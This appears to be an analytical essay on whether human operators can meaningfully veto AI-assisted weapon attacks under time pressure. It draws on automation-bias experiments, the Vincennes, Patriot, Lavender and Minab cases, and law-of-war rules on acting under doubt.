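Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) found in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* that people looking for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on an automated aid when they had less time. Their greater dependence improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* describes an experiment by Rice and Keller in which people under time pressure also complied more with an automated aid.

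Relying more on a machine under time pressure can be sensible, so it isn't necessarily a sign of greater automation bias. In the previous section's example, the operator was right 70 percent of the time, and the machine was right in 63 percent of their disagreements. If time pressure lowers the operator's accuracy to 60 percent, the machine is right in 73 percent of their disagreements.

Other experiments did not find the benefit that Rice and colleagues reported. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image of luggage. When the aid's advice came before people looked at the image, the shorter time limit made them less accurate whether or not they had the aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit reduced accuracy only for people without an aid. The operator at the base sees the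 score first, which is the less favourable order. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

The main results of that study concern accuracy, which could fall because people rely on the aid too little, rely on it at the wrong moments, or search badly. The results therefore don't establish that people rely less on a machine when hurried, though researchers sometimes cite the study as showing this.

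Rieger and colleagues compared five seconds with ten and found no sign that haste increased dependence on the aid. They suggest two reasons why their result differs from Rice and colleagues'. The earlier experiments had much tighter deadlines, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. Also, the aid in Rieger and colleagues' experiment was right only 85 percent of the time, and volunteers did slightly better without it (88.3 percent) than with it (86.3 percent), so they had little reason to rely on it.

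A later study with a highly reliable aid, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, fits this explanation fairly well. Time pressure made people worse at telling bags with weapons from bags without them when they worked alone, but not when they had the aid. They also searched less when hurried and when aided, which suggests they followed the aid without checking it thoroughly. People with the aid still did worse than the aid alone.

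The closest match to a ten-second veto window comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. In both sessions, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The estimates came from a working program that made its own mistakes, whereas many experiments on automation bias use random advice.

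Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, a cut-off used in genetic testing. Experts changed a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7 percent in both conditions. The 280 cases include ones in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so when a correct expert received wrong advice, the rate of such changes must have been higher. However, the AI may not have caused every change, because an expert's second estimate, made two weeks later, may cross the cut-off anyway.

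The countdown increased experts' average reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure. When wrong advice led experts to abandon a correct answer, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, though each average comes from only 19 cases.

Overall, the AI helped. It cut hurried experts' average error from 15.3 points to 12.2, which is lower than the 13.6 points for experts working alone with no countdown. If targeting software helped as much, a rushed operator with a score could make fewer mistakes than an unhurried operator without one.

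Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, studied a task closer to approving or rejecting an attack. Participants accepted or rejected software's choice of an uncrewed vehicle for each mission. They judged the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. More information about the software's reasoning made them more accurate, but they still did worse with less time.

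These experiments give stronger evidence that haste weakens checking than that it increases deference to the machine. People seem most likely to rely on a machine when the deadline leaves them too little time to do the task themselves and the machine is clearly better at it. Nobody has directly tested this explanation on people deciding whether to veto a weapon's attack.

### Soldiers with an imperfect identification aid

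In Kogler's experiment, twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition under time stress. Their pop-up targets were 75 to 200 metres away and stayed up for three or four seconds. Each round had ten enemy targets and five friendly ones in different camouflage. The soldiers wore tinted goggles that made the range look darker, and the darkest pair let through 2 percent of the light.

In some rounds, soldiers could press a button on the rifle to query the target and hear "friend" or "unknown" through a headset. A perfect version of the aid identified all five friendly targets. A "60 percent" version identified three and returned "unknown" for the other two, as it did for every enemy. Kogler told the soldiers which version they had.

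| Goggles | Friendly targets shot, no aid | 60 percent aid | Perfect aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Darker | 22 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Darkest | 41 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Even the flawed aid prevented many mistakes. The aid didn't slow the soldiers down, and they missed about one enemy target in ten with or without it.

Kogler warns that soldiers may misuse an unreliable aid. For example, soldiers wearing the darkest goggles shot 17 friendly targets while using one. Twelve soldiers each faced two friendly targets that the aid wrongly labeled "unknown", 24 in all. No soldier shot more than two friendly targets in a round with this aid, so the 17 were probably all among those 24. If so, the soldiers shot 71 percent of the mislabeled friendly targets, compared with 68 percent of friendly targets when they had no aid. They seem to have been about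 as bad at catching the aid's errors as at identifying targets without help. In the darker goggles, the corresponding figures are 50 and 37 percent, which may be a sign of overtrust, but the numbers are small.

Kogler did not vary the time limit, so the experiment can't show what effect time pressure had. The soldiers also had to act to fire, whereas an operator with a veto has to act to stop an attack. And unlike a hostility score, which gives an operator reasons to attack, an aid that identifies only friends gives a soldier reasons to hold fire.

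### How many wrong attacks a veto stops

The effect of a veto depends on how many wrong attacks the operator recognises and how often the operator responds in time. Take 100 attacks at a calibrated score of 80 percent, of which 20 are wrong. Let *c* be the share of wrong attacks that the operator would catch, and *r* the share of alerts that the operator answers before the deadline. Then:

wrong attacks that go ahead = 20 × (1 − r × c)

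Of 20 wrong attacks, an operator who answers every alert and catches half lets 10 through. One who catches a tenth lets 18 through. One who would catch half but misses the deadline 40 percent of the time lets through 20 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 14. This assumes that the operator is equally likely to miss the deadline on easy and hard cases. Hard cases take longer, so more than 14 would probably get through.

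Operators also stop valid attacks by mistake. If *f* is the share of valid attacks they would wrongly veto, the number stopped is 80 × r × f. There are four valid attacks for every wrong one, so even a small *f* matters. The table sets *f* at 10 percent.

| Operator | Wrong attacks that go ahead | Valid attacks stopped | Automatic fire beats holding fire if a wrong attack is less than this many times as bad as a missed enemy |
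|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Catches half | 10 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Catches a tenth | 18 | 8 | 4.0 |
| Catches half, misses 40 percent of deadlines | 14 | 5 | 5.4 |

The last column compares letting the weapon fire under supervision with never firing at a score of 80 percent, which would let all 80 enemies through. With no operator, the limit is four times, as before. An operator who catches half of the wrong attacks raises the limit to 7.2 times. An operator who catches a tenth doesn't raise it, because vetoing a tenth of both wrong and valid attacks is no better than vetoing at random.

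A commander who overestimates how many errors the operator will veto can therefore permit automatic fire when holding fire would do less harm. Suppose the commander thinks a wrong attack is six times as bad as a missed enemy, and permits automatic fire at 80 percent, believing the operator will catch half of the errors. Over 100 contacts, he expects 10 wrong attacks and 8 missed enemies. Counting a missed enemy as 1, the expected harm is 10 × 6 + 8 = 68, which is less than the 80 from holding fire. If the operator catches only a tenth of the errors, there are 18 wrong attacks and the harm is 18 × 6 + 8 = 116, so the base should have held its fire.

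The outcome also depends on what happens when the operator doesn't answer in time. If the operator who misses 40 percent of deadlines instead had to approve each attack, every unanswered alert would block one. Only 6 wrong attacks would go ahead, down from 14, but the base would lose about 37 valid attacks, up from 5. The better arrangement again depends on how much worse one error is than the other.

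### When the operator and the machine see the same picture

Operators may catch a smaller share of wrong advice in the field than in the laboratory. In the experiments with the robot adviser and with the partly hidden aircraft, the researchers made the advice wrong at random, so it was as likely to be wrong about an easy case as about a hard one. Real software makes more of its mistakes on hard cases, which are often hard for the operator too.

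Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the vehicles are in clear view and half are in dust. The operator recognises 90 percent of harmless vehicles in clear view and 30 percent in dust. If the 20 wrong attacks fall at random, 10 are in clear view and 10 in dust, and the operator catches 9 + 3 = 12 of them, or 60 percent. If 18 of the 20 are in dust, an equally skilled operator catches only 1.8 + 5.4 = 7.2 on average, or 36 percent.

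Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues against last-moment vetoes in an essay for the Modern War Institute. His example is a white van in a combat zone after intelligence has linked a white van to a threat. A soldier would look for clues such as the van's movements and its distance from known threats. Santoro argues that if those clues are reliable enough to guide a soldier, engineers could build them into the software. If the situation is too unusual for the software, he doubts that a stressed person would do better. He proposes that people set the balance between the two kinds of error in advance, then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong instead of second-guessing individual attacks.

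The argument is persuasive when the operator has only the software's own data. It is weaker when the operator knows something that isn't in that data, for example that a bakery van comes to the gate every morning. Engineers could add the bakery's schedule to the software, but they can't anticipate every such fact. Watching for system-wide failure is also slow, because a pattern of wrong attacks becomes visible only after several have happened.

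People and software also sometimes fail on different inputs. The AI in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because engineers had trained it on only one of the three image collections. An experienced pathologist has seen many more kinds of slide. Similarly, software trained without images of snow might misidentify a snow-covered bus that a driver would recognise. Operators should catch more of these errors than errors caused by a blurred picture.

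### Whether the oversight is only nominal

Critics conclude that a person with only a few seconds and no evidence beyond the AI's output is not really supervising. Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes someone who merely confirms that output as "structurally present but functionally absent". He also says the software may have discarded other interpretations of the scene before anyone looks. If the screen shows only a highlighted vehicle labelled "80 percent hostile", a reviewer in a hurry is unlikely to consider that a delivery truck would look the same.

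Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, but doesn't conclude that people need more control. On American aircraft carriers, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The example shows that intervention can be harmful, but it applies less well to targeting, because engineers know the right answer for a launch and can test it thousands of times, which they can't do for the identity of a stranger's car.

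Defenders of quick vetoes first argue that missile defence leaves no time for anything better, and Talbert accepts this. Patriot crews, for example, have had only seconds to decide. This argument is weaker for a slow target such as the vehicle at the base, because a commander can slow the vehicle with barriers or start the countdown when it is farther away. The ten seconds are therefore partly the commander's choice.

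A second reply is that a person may still catch gross errors. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of an American nuclear attack was false. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve a massive salvo, not the few missiles the system reported. He could catch the error because that knowledge came from outside the warning system. However, Petrov had minutes rather than seconds, and Kania thinks another officer might well have trusted the computers.

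An operator who catches only gross errors could still save many lives. Suppose that 19 of the 20 wrongly targeted vehicles carry two people each and the other is a bus carrying 40. An operator who recognises only the bus stops 5 percent of the wrong attacks but saves 40 of the 78 people. A veto can therefore be useful even with a low catch rate, and a good evaluation would record which errors the operator catches as well as how many.

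The third reply is that people without machines also make terrible mistakes. In Kogler's experiment, soldiers without an aid shot a third of the friendly targets when wearing clear goggles and two thirds when wearing the darkest ones. These errors are a good reason to give soldiers a reliable identification aid, but they don't show that a hurried supervisor improves on the aid's decisions. In the luggage experiments, people usually made the results of a highly reliable aid worse. An army could test whether its own operators do better by slipping known civilian vehicles into realistic drills and counting the wrong attacks the operators stop and the valid ones they block.

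## What four attacks show: Flight 655, the Patriot shootdowns, Lavender and Minab

Four real attacks bear on the critics' argument, though none closely matches the example of the operator at the base. Unlike participants in experiments, the people involved faced danger, and their mistakes killed people. People launched or approved all four attacks, and only one of the systems reportedly gives a numerical rating. Official inquiries cover the two older cases, but the evidence for the two recent ones comes largely from anonymous sources.

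### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iran Air passenger jet over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The crew had mistaken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) later used data tapes from the ship's Aegis system to establish that the plane had climbed steadily, inside the corridor, until the missiles hit it.

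The airliner first appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown, assumed enemy" because a standing order required American forces in the Gulf to give that label to every aircraft coming from Iran. The label was not based on any evidence about this plane. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week used the area.

The second label came from a misleading reading. An aircraft's transponder replies to coded radio queries in several modes, and the airliner replied throughout in Mode III, which any aircraft can use. About three minutes into the flight, one operator's readout briefly showed a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had selected the plane as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. The readout didn't follow the plane automatically, and for almost 90 seconds it kept picking up signals from the airfield. The code probably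 came from a military aircraft on the ground. The main Aegis system never recorded that code for the airliner, but the operator announced a possible F-14 and a colleague put that label on the large screen.

From then on, several crew members believed things their own system contradicted. The table compares the tapes with what three of them told investigators.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude a crew member recalled |
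|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| Around the time of launch | 12,000 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |

Memories collected afterwards don't prove what anyone saw at the time. Another man remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which investigators traced to the wreckage as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit. But in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire, crew members reported over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was descending.

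The investigators never fully explained those reports. When one operator read out the plane's distance, others may have mistaken it for the altitude. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a stressed person who is sure of the situation unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The inquiry concluded that nobody had mixed up track numbers, but a mix-up is possible because the airliner's first number had been reassigned to a friendly jet more than 100 miles away, and one operator called up that number for five seconds.

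Rogers learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he fired. He was also directing a fight with Iranian gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard that equipment fell over. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. The large screen in front of Rogers couldn't show altitude, so he relied on his air-warfare adviser. The adviser had the correct altitude on a console in front of him but didn't look at it. He told investigators that data didn't mean anything to him and that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

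An officer stood up and said that the plane might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. He also let the plane pass the 20-mile point at which he had planned to fire. The crew then fumbled the steps needed to launch. One man pressed the same button more than 20 times before the system accepted it, because a colleague hadn't completed an earlier step. The crew spent part of the last two minutes trying to get the missiles to fire, so the case gives little support to the idea that requiring approval makes people stop and think.

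The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same plane. Its captain judged it no threat, and two of his crew took it for an Iranian civilian flight. So it was possible to reach the right answer from the data in the time available. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the plane was not flying toward Sides and Sides was not in a gunfight. The captain also based his judgment partly on the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, so he may have thought the plane was a harmless fighter.

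Senior officers disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. Crist thought the last false report of a descent may have been pivotal, but Crowe thought it probably wasn't. He argued that without the F-14 label, the plane would still have been an "assumed hostile" flying toward the ship from a military airfield and ignoring warnings, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe is right, Rogers had a low threshold for firing and would have fired at an aircraft he knew he hadn't identified.

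Flight 655 is therefore evidence against the claim that people defer to machines, at least on altitude, where the crew would have done better to believe their screens. It gives some support to the claim that people read uncertain information as certain. The aircraft's identification changed from "unknown" to "F-14" because of a single stray code, and few people in the room questioned it again. But a machine produced that code, so the crew did trust a machine too much when identifying the aircraft.

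### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. The symbol showed a category but no probability. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because the aircraft, which had just begun its descent, met very broad criteria covering the many such missiles available worldwide. The British board thought that the army should have used much tighter criteria, based on the known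 threat from Iraq.

The crew had few ways to check the symbol:

- **The transponder.** They queried the aircraft and got no answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure of a kind that might not have shown up in the cockpit.
- **A second set of codes.** All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted identification code, but the battery hadn't loaded it.
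- **Other units.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, and they couldn't see the wider picture of air traffic.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, even if they had not used the extra time to think. This is unusually direct evidence that haste contributed to the deaths.

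The Register (2004) quoted a British account that blamed "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology to make decisions". The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as fully trained, but for generic threats instead of the ones they were likely to meet in Iraq. The Ministry's description fits the evidence better, because the crew followed their training and rules.

The second shootdown killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk in an F/A-18. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been classified as a ballistic missile. The AI Incident Database, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists White's death as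 a misclassification followed by human approval to fire.

The Patriot shootdowns come closest of the four cases to human-on-the-loop control. The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and said that the army had trained operators to trust the software. But according to the British summary, the crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado. The summary calls the battery "autonomous" because it was cut off from its headquarters, not because the weapon fired by itself. The shootdowns show what can happen when people supervise a highly automated system, but they don't show a veto arriving too late.

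The Patriot shootdowns also show that software that rarely mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy can still be wrong in a large share of its engagements when real targets are rare. In the 30 days that the board examined, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The batteries also mistakenly engaged two coalition aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. But if those eleven were all of Patriot's engagements, 18 percent of them were mistakes.

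The crew gave the silent transponder too much weight, for the same reason. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. If even 1 percent of the 41,000 friendly flights had failed to answer (an invented figure), 410 would have been silent. With so few enemy missiles in the air, nearly everything that failed to answer would have been a friendly aircraft with a fault.

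It's harder to say that the crew overtrusted the machine, in the sense of relying on it against other evidence, because the evidence they had agreed with it. The overtrust was mostly in the army's training, rules and software settings, which were designed for heavy missile attacks and few friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board judged that a design like this would be needed in such attacks. Patriot was also substantially successful against missiles, with eight of the nine Iraqi missiles counted as stopped and the ninth as probably stopped. More hesitant crews might have saved the three airmen but let a missile through.

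### Lavender

Lavender, the Israeli system that rates people from 1 to 100, is the only one of the four cases with a reported numerical score. Abraham wrote in +972 Magazine (2024) that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and the army relied on it almost completely. The investigation draws on six Israeli intelligence officers, each identified only by an initial.

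The Israeli military disputes this account. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that its information systems are only tools for analysts, and that analysts must check each target independently. Human Rights Watch (2024) called Lavender's ratings problematic and risky, but it relied partly on press reports, so its assessment is not fully independent confirmation.

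If the officers' account is right, the people approving strikes made little use of the rating itself. Commanders reportedly set the rating above which a person became a target, and officers then received names that had already passed that threshold. One officer said they treated the result as if it were a human decision. That is deference to the system, but nobody has described an officer seeing a rating of 80 and taking it for certainty.

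The army also seems to have known roughly how often Lavender was wrong. According to Abraham, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent had links to Hamas. The army then approved general use of the list. Unlike many accuracy figures, this one is a predictive value, meaning the share of flagged people who were correctly flagged. A sample of 300 with 10 percent errors would put the true error rate at roughly 7 to 14 percent. If the error rate for the whole list was 10 percent, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong.

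The real error rate could be higher than 10 percent. A link to Hamas doesn't necessarily make someone a fighter, and if commanders lowered the cut-off after the check, they would have added people with weaker evidence against them. Even so, an army that measures a 10 percent error rate and goes ahead has accepted the risk of wrong attacks, rather than mistaken 90 percent accuracy for certainty. Accepting that risk makes sense only if it considers a wrong attack less than nine times as bad as missing a militant.

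Abraham reported that officers did not have to find out why Lavender had chosen a person or look at the raw intelligence. One source called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp". The 20-second check was mainly to make sure that the target was male, since a woman on the list was presumably a mistake. Checking the target's sex could not catch men listed by mistake, and a system trained on the characteristics of known militants would probably pick out mostly men even when it was wrong. If a tenth of the 3,700 wrong names belonged to women, a flawless check would remove 370 and leave 3,330.

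At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours. Ten officers could finish in less than three days of eight-hour shifts. Giving each name ten minutes would take about 6,170 hours, or eight such shifts for a hundred officers. That is a serious commitment of staff in a war, but hardly impossible. The short review was a decision about how much checking was worth doing. (Lavender marked these people as possible targets, and the army did not necessarily attack or even review them all.)

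No public count shows how many people died because Lavender misidentified someone, and misidentification may not have been the main cause of civilian deaths. Abraham's sources said that the army would accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. If nine targets in ten were correctly identified, and attacks on right and wrong targets killed the same number of bystanders on average, then 90 percent of the bystanders died in attacks on correctly identified people, and even a perfectly accurate score that operators fully understood would not have prevented those deaths.

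### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a republished Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. It reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian figures are higher. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, gives 168, and The New York Times (2026) cited Iranian officials who put the toll at at least 175. Bloomberg reported two missile hits, while an analysis by Just Security reported three strikes.

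The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite pictures showed that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database.

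The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds, citing The New York Times, that targeting staff used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, unless the military's picture was older than reported or staff failed to recognise what it showed. Either way, the people choosing targets didn't have, or didn't use, existing information that could have stopped the attack.

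Maven, the American decision-support system, was central to the process. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Staff entered the school site into Maven under its old classification, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Maven also takes in data from language models such as Anthropic's Claude. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

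The officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, the headquarters that conducted the attack, relied too much on Maven's AI, in particular by expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why the staff expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

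Palantir's reply and the officials' account can both be true, because software can work as designed while its users count on a check that it doesn't perform. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 target records are out of date. Staff who think the software catches 90 percent of these will expect two to remain, and may reasonably spend their time on other work. If the software isn't checking at all, all 20 remain, and the staff's failure to look for them resembles an error of omission.

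The Minab attack is a case of overtrust, but nobody has reported that Maven gave the school a probability or a grade, or that anyone mistook such a score for certainty.

The people who approved the Minab strike also had more than seconds to decide. But the administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left less time to finalise targets. With Maven, preparing lists of proposed targets took several minutes, compared with hours of staff work in earlier wars. The Minab site still had to pass through later stages that traditionally involve lawyers and commanders. People approved the attack on the school, just as people reportedly approved the strikes on Lavender's targets, so neither case involved a weapon firing because nobody vetoed it.

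Semafor's sources blame people and old data instead of AI. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. This is persuasive about where the error began, but it doesn't explain why nobody made the comparison. One possible reason is that reviewers thought Maven would have warned them. Another is that the staff who might have asked for the comparison had gone. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams by about 90 percent, and Central Command's from ten people to one. None of these teams reviewed the site, partly because planners hadn't involved them. The officials were unsure whether such a review would have caught the mistake.

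The evidence needed to choose among these explanations is still secret. By September, the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. That month, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that officials would withhold the inquiry's findings until after the November elections. Newsweek reported that they were still unreleased on 26 November. Until the findings are released, the claim of overtrust depends on what anonymous officials have chosen to tell reporters.

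### How the cases compare

The table sets the four cases against the critics' five claims.

| Claim | Flight 655 | Patriot | Lavender | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score is not the chance the operator needs | Partly: "assumed enemy" was a default | Yes: the label ignored how rare such missiles were | Probably: the rating reflected resemblance to militants | No known score, but the record was out of date |
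| The operator reads it as certain | Partly: one stray code settled the identification | Unclear: the symbol gave no probability | No evidence: the army had measured the errors | No evidence |
| The operator defers to the machine | No on altitude, yes on the stray code | Yes, as trained | Yes, if the officers' account is right | Reportedly, by expecting a check it didn't make |
| Short time defeats review | Partly | Yes | Yes, but the army chose the pace | Hurried planning, not a countdown |
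| Civilians die as a result | About 290 died, but reviewers disputed the cause | No: three military airmen died | Probably, but nobody has counted | More than 150 died, but the part played by overtrust is unproven |

The second row supports the critics least. Nobody in these cases is known to have seen a number well short of 100 and treated it as certain, perhaps partly because the screens rarely showed one. The Vincennes and Patriot crews saw labels, which leave out the doubt that the critics expect an operator to ignore. Commanders and engineers had settled how much evidence justified each label long before anyone had to decide whether to fire.

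Telling operators to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado, but the Vincennes crew needed to trust the altitude on their consoles more. It would be better to tell operators which outputs are reliable. The identification supervisor on the Vincennes, for example, needed to know that his readout could still be picking up signals from the airfield after the plane had left it.

More time would not always have helped either. Reviews lasted 20 seconds for a name on Lavender's list, about a minute for the Patriot crew and four minutes for Rogers, and the planners of the Minab strike had longer still. In each case, the people deciding lacked evidence that could contradict the identification. The Vincennes had the right altitude on a screen that the adviser didn't look at. The Patriot crew's headquarters had a fuller view of the air traffic, and the analyst's note about Minab sat in a separate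 system. Lavender's reviewers could reportedly have examined the raw intelligence but didn't have to. Extra time helps if people use it to get such evidence, or if the software corrects itself while they wait, as with the Tornado.

These cases can't show how often supervision fails, because they are known for having gone wrong. Operators who correctly hold fire are rarely investigated. Crowe's review mentions in just one sentence that, the day before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the crew of another American ship, USS Halsey, warned away an Iranian F-14 they considered a possible threat.

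## When acting on an uncertain identification is unlawful

A mistaken attack isn't always unlawful, which complicates the critics' fifth claim, that the earlier failures lead to unlawful killings. The law of war judges attackers largely by what they knew, what they could have found out in time, and what they did about their doubts. Whether an operator read a score correctly therefore doesn't determine whether the operator broke the law.

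### What the treaty requires

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under the principle of distinction in Article 48, each side must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct its operations only against military objectives.

Under article 50(1), if there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If there is doubt about whether such an object is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't. Both rules plausibly apply to an ordinary car approaching the base with unidentified people inside.

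Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. If any doubt counted, an operator could never let the weapon fire at a score of 80 percent, or even 99. Some governments have rejected that reading. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the presumption about persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after commanders have assessed the information reasonably available to them. It added that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect their troops.

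Article 57, on precautions, requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Governments generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

With a supervised weapon, these duties arise at different times. The commander who turns on the automatic mode has to do much of the verification before any vehicle appears, by testing the software on that road and choosing the score at which the weapon fires. The operator can cancel an attack by vetoing it, and must do so if they see a school bus on the camera. If the operator has no time to look at the camera, the mistake never becomes apparent, and the legal question is whether the commander could feasibly have allowed more time.

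Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army that deliberately shortens the time for verification can't use the lack of time as an excuse. The argument is persuasive for the vehicle at the base, where the ten seconds are partly the commander's choice, but not for a ship's crew facing an incoming missile.

A high score also covers only part of what an attacker must verify. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of such software into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. For the vehicle, these stages roughly correspond to deciding what kinds of vehicle are lawful targets, whether this is one of them, and whether the weapon is aimed at the right one. The 80 percent score helps with classification, but it can't correct a commander's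 mistaken belief that every pickup truck is a lawful target.

The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, so it isn't bound by it, though it accepts some of the treaty's rules as customary law. Until July 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. The revised manual requires decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. It doesn't attach a percentage to "indicates", and an American commander could argue that a well-tested score of 80 percent is enough.

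### How much doubt bars an attack

One approach is to set a fixed level of certainty. In 2013 the Obama administration required, before a drone strike outside an active war zone, "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. This policy went beyond what the administration believed the law required. A fixed level is hard for a commander in a hurry to argue away, but soldiers defending themselves can seldom reach it. It also doesn't eliminate mistakes. If "near certainty" means 95 percent, one in 20 attacks that barely meet the standard will be wrong.

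Another approach is to judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have believed. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied such a test in 2003 when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. The judges held that soldiers may not attack a person unless it is reasonable, given the information they have, to believe that the person is a combatant. This test fits very different situations, but it gives an operator little guidance in advance. It may also weaken over time, because if every army relies on hostility scores, relying on one will start to look reasonable.

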